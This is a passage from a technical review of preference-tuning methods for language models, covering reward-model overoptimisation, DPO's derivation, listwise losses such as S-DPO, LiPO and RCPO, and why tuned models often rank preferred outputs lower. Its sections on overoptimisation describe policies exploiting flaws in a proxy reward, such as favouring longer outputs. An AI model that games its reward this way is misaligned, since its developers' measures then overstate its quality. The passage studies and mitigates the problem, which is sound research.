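Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods overoptimise even though they have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They tuned models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven settings controlling how far the policy could move from the reference model, and used GPT-4 to compare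 the summaries with the human-written ones.

Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so these data don't show which formula is better.

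This happens because comparisons constrain only the outputs they contain. Suppose a dataset has two contradictory judgements, one that summary A is better than B and the other that B is better than A, and the reference model gives A and B the same probability. DPO's loss is then lowest when the tuned policy also gives them equal probabilities. The loss is the same whether these are 0.5 each, or 0.01 each with the remaining 0.98 on a summary C that nobody has judged. In a toy problem with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to outputs outside the data.

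### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as:

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

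The argument treats responses as random draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so they can at most identify the best of 2M draws, which is on average no more than σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. Separately, a policy that stays within a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies.

The divergence K should therefore grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling M adds only 0.69 to log M, so it justifies only a little more divergence. Returns on data also diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent.

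To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. With clean labels, a curve based on √log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation across models (R²). The fit was about as good when they reweighted the same responses by their scores, as an idealised version of reinforcement learning would. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the curve explained 95 to 96 per cent of the variation.

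The evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is strong, since curves based on M or √M fitted far worse. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because for the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well with clean labels and slightly better with noisy ones. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore reflects more varied prompts as well as more comparisons. The researchers have not yet tested the rule with human labels or by training a policy.

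### Stopping early and correcting for length

The easiest remedy is to stop training when output quality is near its peak. Rafailov and colleagues found that policies with a loose limit on divergence often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The peak is hard to identify during training because the proxy score is still rising. With DPO, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on comparisons reliably predicted the win rate. Developers need a separate check, such as having people judge samples from several stages of training.

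Stopping early also does not raise the peak in output quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that reducing optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward.

Correcting for length addresses one known weakness of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction improved length-adjusted win rates, but the policy still overoptimised, perhaps more than before, and at low divergence it did worse than ordinary DPO. Tuning can evidently exploit features other than length.

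### Using several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an output that one of them overrates should get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random starting weights and data orders. They compared ways of combining the scores. Suppose two summaries receive these:

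| Summary | Five scores | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The mean favours A because of one very high score, which may be a mistake. Taking the lowest score favours B, as does subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean.

The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some tests, flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, they saw no overoptimisation when they used the reward models' lowest score or penalised disagreement between the models. Using the mean score still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter reward models, using five instead of one improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

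With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, which caused almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding, since a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline may also stop the policy before it reaches peak quality.

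Five reward models take more memory and computation than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports similar gold scores from a single network with three output heads and from three separate reward models. Neither design can detect an error that all the scores share. If the comparisons favour long summaries, every reward model trained on them is likely to do the same, and penalising disagreement between the scores will not correct that bias.

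### Collecting fresh comparisons

Developers can find the reward model's errors by collecting new comparisons of the tuned policy's own outputs. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that the final gold score would rise by βd log k if developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and retrained the reward model for each. In the earlier example, four rounds would add 2.05 to the peak of 1.48. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

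Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy and scored the outputs with a gold model. The first-round policy's gold scores collapsed to below zero at divergences above about 200. After four rounds, scores stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

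Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well, although it helped more when the models were larger.

Starting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised. This result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' estimate, which assumes short rounds, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in each round. Developers who want to continue from the previous policy should therefore stop each round before quality starts to fall.

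## Learning from pairs and lists without a separate reward model

In RLHF, the comparisons are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and tunes the policy directly on the comparisons, using a loss much like the one that trains a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived this loss from the same objective that PPO optimises. Other researchers have since extended the loss from pairs to lists, which suits recommenders because a user's log shows the few items they chose out of thousands.

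### Deriving the loss

For a post x, RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy has the form given in the section on reinforcement learning:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

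The objective can be written as β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* maximises the objective.

The formula is no use for computing the best policy, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible summary. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10¹⁸⁸ texts of 40 tokens. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

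$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both summaries are of the same post, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. Let g*(y) be the ratio in the remaining term, which is how many times as likely the best policy is as the reference model to write y. Then:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\log g^*(y_1)-\beta\log g^*(y_2)\big)$$

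The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of π* and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by β log(π/π_ref), the *implicit reward*. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can take this form once a suitable constant is added for each post. Comparisons cannot determine that constant, so the substitution does not restrict which preferences can be represented.

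At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the preferred summary's probability and halves the other's. The difference in implicit reward is then 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the loss falls only to 0.63. To predict a 69 per cent preference, as the earlier reward model did with a score difference of 0.8, the policy must shift the odds between the two summaries by a factor of about 3,000. This is a factor of 1.22 per token if the shift is spread evenly over the 40 tokens of one summary.

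Each update raises the preferred summary's probability and lowers the other's. As with a reward model, the update is larger when the model had given the annotator's choice a low probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

### DPO and PPO on the same summaries

Rafailov and colleagues tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on the Reddit comparisons. With each method at its best sampling setting, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's about 57 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the references 36 per cent of the time and PPO's beat them 26 per cent of the time.

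People chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47 per cent of the time when prompted to judge only which summary better covered the important information, and 54 per cent when prompted to judge conciseness as well. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because it produced judgements closer to people's.

*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) compared PPO and DPO on a smaller model and found almost the same win rates. But Raheja and Pochhi cite studies in which PPO did better than DPO when the comparisons lacked variety. Theory predicts this, because PPO can find a good kind of summary by sampling it, whereas DPO gets no direct signal about outputs missing from its data. DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the comparisons cover what any policy might write, while PPO needs coverage only of what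 the best policy would write. The public Reddit comparisons probably suit DPO because they draw on dozens of models.

DPO also loses some of the KL penalty's protection. PPO penalises the policy for its distance from the reference model throughout training. DPO's derivation assumes the policy is already optimal, so the penalty does not constrain it before it reaches that point. Raheja and Pochhi see this as a reason DPO overfits more easily.

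### The same loss in recommendation

Recommender researchers had been using a loss of this form for years. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, pointed out that the usual methods for learning from clicks and purchases did not directly optimise the ranking of items. Their Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) instead compares an item that the user chose with one that they did not:

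$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPR}}=-\log\sigma\big(f(u,i_+)-f(u,i_-)\big)$$

Here f(u, i) is the model's score for user u and item i. (The full criterion also includes a term that keeps the model's parameters small.)

To apply DPO to recommendation, let x be the user's history and let the outputs be titles. Suppose the reference model knows nothing about the user and gives each of N titles the probability 1/N. Every implicit reward is then β log π(y | x) + β log N, the second term cancels in the difference, and the DPO loss becomes:

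$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_+\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_-\mid x)\big)$$

This is BPR with f = β log π. Chen, Tan and colleagues pointed out the connection and see it as a reason to expect DPO to suit recommendation better than training on chosen items alone.

The match is only approximate in practice because the reference model is usually a recommender already fine-tuned on user histories. The loss then measures how much each title's probability has changed relative to the reference model, but the system ranks titles by the probability itself, so a pair can have a low loss and still be in the wrong order.

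### One preferred item against several negatives

A recommender's data can supply many negatives for each chosen item. Developers could split them into pairs, but Chen, Tan and colleagues compare the chosen item with all of them at once. Their method, softmax-DPO (S-DPO), starts from the Plackett-Luce model and adds up the probabilities of every order that puts the chosen item first. The sum reduces to the softmax formula for picking the best of several outputs:

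$$P(y_+\text{ first}\mid x)=\frac{e^{\hat r(y_+)}}{e^{\hat r(y_+)}+\sum_{j}e^{\hat r(y_j)}}$$

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, and the sum runs over the negatives. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With one negative, it reduces to the DPO loss, and with a uniform reference model, it reduces to the softmax loss that many recommenders already use.

Suppose the chosen film has an implicit reward of 0.5 and three negatives have 0.2, 0 and −1.

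| Film | Implicit reward | Exponential | Probability of coming first | Share of the downward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.39 | – |
| Negative A | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.29 | 47% |
| Negative B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 39% |
| Negative C | −1 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 14% |

The loss is −log 0.39, or 0.94. An update raises the log-probability of the chosen film and lowers those of the negatives, especially negative A, the negative the model currently favours most. Chen, Tan and colleagues credit this focus on hard negatives for much of the method's advantage over DPO in their recommendation tests.

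In this example the advantage is small, because DPO on the three separate pairs would already direct 43 per cent of its push at negative A. The advantage grows when one negative has a much higher implicit reward than the others. If A's implicit reward were 3, S-DPO would give it 94 per cent of the push. DPO would give it only 62 per cent, because no single pair in DPO can have a weight above 1. The stronger push is useful if A is a real mistake, but A may also be a false negative, like *Arrival* in the earlier example, and S-DPO would then concentrate on the wrong film.

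### When a user likes several items

Often a user has liked several items, and nothing shows which of them they like best. The data then say only that each liked item should rank above each negative. Suppose Mira liked the first two films in the table, so that only B and C are negatives. Under Plackett-Luce, there are two ways for both liked films to come out on top, and their probabilities add up:

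$$0.389\times 0.472+0.288\times 0.547=0.341$$

In the first product, the film with reward 0.5 comes first and the other liked film is the best of the remaining three. The second product covers the reverse order. With k liked films there are k! orders, or 120 for five films and more than 3.6 million for ten. A more efficient formula needs only 2ᵏ terms, but that is still over a million for 20 films. The order of the negatives does not matter, because only the sum of the exponentials of their rewards enters the calculation.

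Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, replaced this probability with one that is easy to compute. Imagine drawing k films at random, with replacement, where each film's chance is its share of the total of all the exponentials. The new quantity is the probability that the draws produce each liked film exactly once and no negative:

$$P_{\text{Mult}}=k!\prod_{e\,\in\,\text{liked}}\frac{e^{\hat r(e)}}{\sum_{j}e^{\hat r(j)}}$$

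The sum in the denominator covers the liked films and the negatives. For Mira's two films, the probability is 2 × 0.389 × 0.288, or 0.224. It cannot exceed the Plackett-Luce probability, because some draws repeat a film, so the Mult-DPO loss is an upper bound on the exact loss. Here the Mult-DPO loss is 1.50 and the exact loss is 1.08.

Zhu and colleagues also proved a limit on the gap between the losses:

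$$(k-1)\log\left(1+\frac{A}{B}\right)$$

A is the sum of the exponentials for the liked items and B is the sum for the negatives. In the example, the limit is 1.13 and the actual gap is 0.42. With 20 negatives that each have a reward of 0, the gap would shrink to 0.06. The guarantee weakens as training succeeds, because A grows relative to B. This supports the researchers' suggestion to use more or harder negatives. The substitute also favours equal rewards for all the liked items, even when they already rank far above every negative, and the data provide no basis for this.

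If users give star ratings, an extension of the method ranks five-star items above all others, then four-star items above those that remain, and so on.

### Training on a whole ranking

Unlike in recommendation, a person or a model can rank several text responses to the same prompt. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) train on the full ranking in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. Their loss, PRO, applies the Plackett-Luce model to the policy itself, comparing each response with all those ranked below it. PRO scores each response by its average log-probability per token, so it needs no reference model. An extra term trains the policy to reproduce the best response, which keeps its writing fluent. If a reward model has scored the responses, PRO also penalises much worse responses more than slightly worse ones.

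The researchers tuned LLaMA 7B on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, first as pairs and then with a third response from another model. The table gives the average reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, from a reward model not used in training.

| Responses for each prompt | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 52.75 | 55.35 |
| Pair plus one from Alpaca, a small open model | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Pair plus one from ChatGPT | 64.10 | 67.97 |

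ChatGPT's responses scored 68.48, so PRO nearly matched a much stronger model. But most of the improvement came from the data, since adding ChatGPT's responses raised PRO's score by 12.6 points and DPO's by 11.4. The PPO baseline scored 48.93 on the original pairs, hardly better than supervised fine-tuning at 48.83, so the experiment is not good evidence that PRO beats well-run reinforcement learning.

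### Weighting pairs by their effect on the ranking

A ranking alone doesn't show how far apart the responses are in quality. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two lists, one with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A loss that uses only the order treats these lists alike, although the order of the second could easily be noise.

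Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as a query and the responses as documents, which allows them to borrow losses from learning to rank. DPO's loss turns out to be RankNet's, with implicit rewards as the scores. Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, applies it to every pair in the list but multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

$$\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

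Here ψ is a response's label and τ is its current position when the responses are ranked by the policy's implicit rewards. A pair's weight is how much DCG, which is NDCG before normalisation, would change if the two responses swapped places. When both lists are in the right order, the top pair in the first list gets about 58 times the weight of the top pair in the second.

To test the LiPO-λ loss on Reddit posts, the researchers had a 770-million-parameter model write eight summaries of each post. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared the summaries in pairs, and each summary's label was its average chance of winning. People then compared summaries from three policies, tuned with LiPO-λ, DPO and a Plackett-Luce loss like PRO's. They preferred the LiPO-λ policy's summary in 40 per cent of cases, the DPO policy's in 19 per cent and the Plackett-Luce policy's in 16 per cent, and the rest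 were ties. The average scores on a five-point quality scale were closer, at 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 respectively.

The difference was smaller when a language model judged the summaries. It preferred LiPO-λ's summaries to the reference texts 68.3 per cent of the time, against 67.1 per cent for each of the other two losses, a difference within the margin of error. DPO trained on all the pairs in each list, so the test isolates the effect of the weights fairly well. A softmax loss reached only 58.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues explain that softmax works best when few items have a positive label, as with clicks, whereas sampled summaries are all plausible to some degree. The softmax result is therefore not evidence against using S-DPO for recommendation.

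Liu and colleagues also trained on human rankings, without a reward model. LiPO-λ won 27.1 per cent of the time and DPO 25.5 per cent, but the test set had 155 prompts, so the difference amounts to two or three prompts.

*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) introduces DRPO, which optimises an approximation of NDCG directly. Gradient descent can't optimise NDCG itself, because a small change in a score has no effect until two responses swap places, and then NDCG jumps. DRPO instead sorts the responses with soft swaps. If a good response (label 1) scores 0.1 more than a bad one (label 0), a soft swap might assign the top position 60 per cent to the good response and 40 per cent to the bad one. The approximate NDCG is then 0.72 instead of 1, and it rises smoothly as the good response's score increases. The score is again the average log-probability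 per token, with a margin that depends on rank.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 judged the responses of a 1.8-billion-parameter DRPO model better than the dataset's preferred responses 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 63.0 per cent for LiPO and 56.2 per cent for DPO applied to all pairs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO led LiPO by only 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, after adjusting for length, and it scored slightly lower on MT-Bench. When Zhou and colleagues replaced parts of the method in their smallest model, performance fell by 9.7 points without the NDCG loss and by 4.5 points without the new score.

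In these experiments, NDCG measures how well the policy orders candidate responses during training. The tests score the single response that the policy writes, so they provide no evidence about search results or recommendations. The same applies to *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024), which also uses NDCG as a training objective and reports better results than earlier pairwise and listwise losses.

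### Choosing the best few

Ranking a long list is hard, and the order of the worst responses may be mostly noise. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) proposes ranked choice preference optimisation (RCPO), in which the judge picks only the best response from a set or ranks the best few. RCPO can turn a wide range of the choice models used in economics and marketing research into a loss for training a policy. With the standard softmax model and a single choice, this gives the S-DPO loss.

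Tang and Feng got their best results from a Mallows model, which depends only on the order of the options. Each step down the true ranking multiplies an option's chance of being chosen by a constant. If the constant is 0.5, the three options in a set have chances of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, however much they differ in quality.

This changes which mistakes the policy learns from. In DPO, a pair gets nearly the full weight when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the preferred one. With the Mallows loss, the weight is greatest when the two implicit rewards are equal. For an equal pair, the weight is 0.5 in DPO and 0.25 in the Mallows loss. If the rejected response's reward is higher by 4, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02. The Mallows loss therefore nearly ignores such a pair, which is sensible if the label is wrong, but means the policy learns almost nothing from the pair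 if the label is right.

The main experiment tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on sets of five responses. The table gives win rates in per cent against responses from two versions of GPT-4, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Loss and data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| Mallows, pairs | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Softmax, best two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
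| Mallows, best two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

The gain of almost 13 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 shrinks to less than one after adjustment for length, so longer answers probably explain most of it. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, most of the improvement came from changing the choice model while keeping pairs, and the richer choices added little. Ranking the best three or four instead of the best two brought no consistent benefit. Results on two other base models were mixed.

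### Costs and data needs

DPO uses only two of PPO's four models during training, the policy and the reference model, and it does not generate new text for each batch. Developers also do not need to train a reward model beforehand.

Much of the work on lists brings the reward model back to label the data, as the table shows.

| Loss | Preference data for each input | Source of the labels in the main tests | Reference model |
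|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One pair | People | Yes |
| S-DPO | One preferred item, several negatives | Users' behaviour | Yes |
| Mult-DPO | Several preferred items, several negatives | Users' feedback | Yes |
| PRO | A ranked list | People, plus a reward model for longer lists | No |
| LiPO-λ | A list with graded labels | A reward model | Yes |
| DRPO | A list with graded labels | A reward model or another language model | No |
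| RCPO | The best one or few from a set | A reward model | Yes |

In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) make the same point about RRHF, an early list method that avoids reinforcement learning but still ranks its responses with a reward model. Any errors in that model's rankings pass into the policy. The labelling can also take a lot of computation. LiPO's reward model compares responses in pairs, so eight responses involve 28 pairs and 16 involve 120, although this happens only once, before training. A reward model that scores each response separately, like the one Tang and Feng used, needs only eight or 16 scores.

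The tuning itself also takes longer with larger sets, because the policy must compute a probability for every response. Tang and Feng's training time rose from 2.3 hours with pairs to 3.5 hours with sets of five, and hardly depended on how many of the five the judge had ranked. Recommenders can train on lists more easily, without any reward model, because their logs already contain the preferred items, sampling negatives takes almost no extra work, and titles are short.

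A separate reward model still has the advantage of being able to score outputs nobody has compared, so PPO can train on posts without labels, while DPO is limited to the posts in its comparisons. Developers can work around this by alternating DPO with rounds of new outputs from the latest policy, but people or a model must then judge those outputs. Raheja and Pochhi describe a hybrid that applies DPO's loss to the stored comparisons and measures the KL penalty on newly generated text, which again restrains what the policy writes.

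Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying groups of annotators with different tastes requires rankings of at least three outputs. Pairwise choices alone are not enough, however many are collected.

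## Whether tuned models give preferred outputs a higher probability

In 2024, Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested whether open tuned models give preferred outputs a higher probability than rejected ones. Most did little better than chance, and some did worse, even though DPO's loss falls when a preferred output becomes more probable relative to a rejected one.

### Ranking accuracy in open models

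The researchers measured the ranking accuracy of 14 models with up to 7 billion parameters, four of them preference-tuned. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that a model's probabilities put in the right order. They used 1,000 examples from each of six public datasets. To allow for length, they also compared outputs by their average probability per token (length normalisation).

The table gives results in per cent for Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, before and after DPO.

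| Comparisons | Normalised, before | Normalised, after | Not normalised, before | Not normalised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | 49.5 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 46.5 |
| SHP (Reddit comments) | 43.9 | 42.5 | 23.5 | 23.4 |
| Alpaca Farm (instructions) | 54.5 | 54.3 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Synthetic Instruct (machine-written) | 94.3 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 79.6 |

Tuning hardly changed the figures. For Tülu 2, another open model with a DPO version, every difference on these four datasets was under one percentage point. Accuracy was high only on the synthetic dataset, where it was already high before preference tuning. On UltraFeedback, where a model had to put all four responses in the right order, Zephyr succeeded 3.5 per cent of the time after DPO with length normalisation, compared with 4.2 per cent expected from random ordering.

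### What perfect training would achieve

Low accuracy is not necessarily a failure of training, because the KL penalty ties the policy to a reference model that may itself favour the worse output. Chen and colleagues therefore worked out what a perfectly trained policy would do. Dividing the earlier formula for the best policy's probability of one output by the same formula for the other removes Z(x), and under the Bradley-Terry model the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first output. This gives:

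$$\frac{\pi^*(y_+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_-\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here α is the share of people who prefer the better output, y₊. Suppose α is 0.7 and the reference model makes the worse output 100 times as probable as the better one. The odds of human preference are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. With β at 0.1, the formula raises 2.33 to the tenth power, which is about 4,800, so the best policy makes the better output 48 times as probable as the worse one. With β at 0.5, the formula only squares 2.33, which gives 5.4, so the worse output is still 18 times as probable. The better output becomes the more probable one when β is below 0.18.

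The *ideal* ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that this best policy would order correctly. Chen and colleagues estimated it for five values of β from 0.01 to 10 on Alpaca Farm, where four people voted on each pair. For Zephyr after DPO, the median ideal accuracy was 98 per cent with length normalisation and 99 per cent without. Its actual accuracy was 54 per cent with length normalisation and 42 per cent without.

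The ideal figures are probably too high. When all four voters agreed, the researchers set the odds at about 1,000 to 1, which is far more than four votes can establish. The figures without length normalisation are also hard to reconcile with the formula. With β at 10, odds as high as 1,000 to 1 only double the reference model's ratio, yet the ideal accuracy was at least 90 per cent for every β. The model before DPO ordered 41.5 per cent of pairs correctly, so to reach 90 per cent, the two responses would have to differ in probability by less than a factor of two in more than four fifths of the pairs it got wrong, which seems unlikely for whole responses.

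The formula also depends on the Bradley-Terry model, which does not always hold, as Pukdee and colleagues showed.

### Why wrong orders survive training

The researchers' own training runs provide better evidence. They tuned GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B three times each with DPO on HH-RLHF, and tracked how the models ranked pairs from the training data. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. Accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Until then, training mostly widened the gap between the two outputs in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

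The loss measures change from the reference model, so it can fall while the order stays wrong. Take the pair that the reference model gets wrong by 100 to 1. If training doubles the better output's probability and halves the other's, the loss falls, but the policy still favours the worse output by 25 to 1. Chen and colleagues proved that the order is right only when the loss on the pair is at or below a threshold:

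$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c),\qquad c=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}$$

| Reference model's preference for the worse output | Loss needed for the right order, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.49 |
| 1 million to 1 | 0.22 |
| 10²⁰ to 1 | 0.01 |

Ratios as large as the last one do occur, because small differences multiply over many tokens. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user thanks the assistant for advice on private internet connections. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of further tips, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The Pythia reference model gave the short reply a probability about 10¹⁹⁹ times higher. After training, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05, up from 0.69 at the start, so DPO had made the preferred reply even less likely relative to the rejected one.

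Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in terms of the size of each update in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. Suppose the reference model favours the worse output by 20 to 1, and training has reduced this to 2.7 to 1. With β at 1, the pair's weight in the next update has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, although the model still favours the worse output. They call this *premature satisfaction*. The effect is much weaker at the lower values of β that developers often use. With β at 0.1, the weight in this example would be 0.45, so at such values the effect matters mainly for pairs with larger gaps.

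A better reference model helps only partly. Yuan and colleagues tested one that had already been preference-tuned, and it still ranked about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback's training pairs in the wrong order.

### What ranking accuracy leaves out

As Chen and colleagues point out, a model could learn to classify the stored pairs perfectly and still write badly.

Length also distorts the measure. People usually prefer the longer response, but without length normalisation it usually has the lower probability. This probably explains much of Zephyr's 23 per cent on Reddit comments. Normalisation corrects for length, but the normalised probabilities describe a distribution that the model does not sample from.

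A tuned model that often gives preferred outputs a lower probability may still have learned something about the preferences. DPO's implicit reward depends on how the policy's probability for an output compares with the reference model's, so it can be higher for the preferred output even when the policy gives it a lower probability than the other output. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that, after DPO, rankings by implicit reward and by the policy's probabilities agree only about half the time. In RLHF, the separate reward model may also rank pairs well when the policy trained on its scores does not.

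The relation between ranking accuracy and win rate changes during training. Chen and colleagues measured win rate by having GPT-4 compare Pythia's responses to 500 training prompts with those of the reference model. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. In a second experiment, they varied how much the reference model counted in the loss, from not at all to twice the usual amount. The two measures moved together only when the reference model counted for at least 1.25 times the usual amount, which kept the policy close to its starting point.

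The researchers suggest that widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses eventually damages the writing ability the model acquired in its initial training. DPO can also widen this gap while making both responses less probable. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to add ordinary supervised training on the preferred response.

### Changing the weight of wrong pairs

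Yuan and colleagues changed DPO so that it ignores the reference model on pairs where that model disagrees with the annotator. In their example, this raises the update's weight from 0.12 to 0.73. On Llama 3 8B, with otherwise identical settings, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 60.4 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for DPO, and a judge preferred the new model's responses 56 per cent of the time. The drawback is that when the annotator is wrong and the reference model is right, the new method pushes the tuned model harder towards the mistake.

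*FocalPO* (2025) takes the opposite approach. Because DPO rarely corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly, it gives more weight to pairs already ranked correctly. In tests by Yuan and colleagues on one version of Llama 3, it also beat DPO, with a length-adjusted win rate of 27.2 per cent against 24.3 per cent. Win rates can evidently improve without a special effort to correct wrong rankings.

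In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) set a higher target for pairs that lag behind the others in the same training batch. They compared their method with DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model and requires a fixed gap between the outputs' average log-probabilities per token. The table gives percentages for two versions of Llama 3 8B, one tuned from the base model and one from Meta's instruction-tuned model. In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the better response has the less attractive style.

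| Starting model and method | RM-Bench, all pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 54.6 | 15.0 | 18.2 |
| Base, SimPO | 56.9 | 23.3 | 22.0 |
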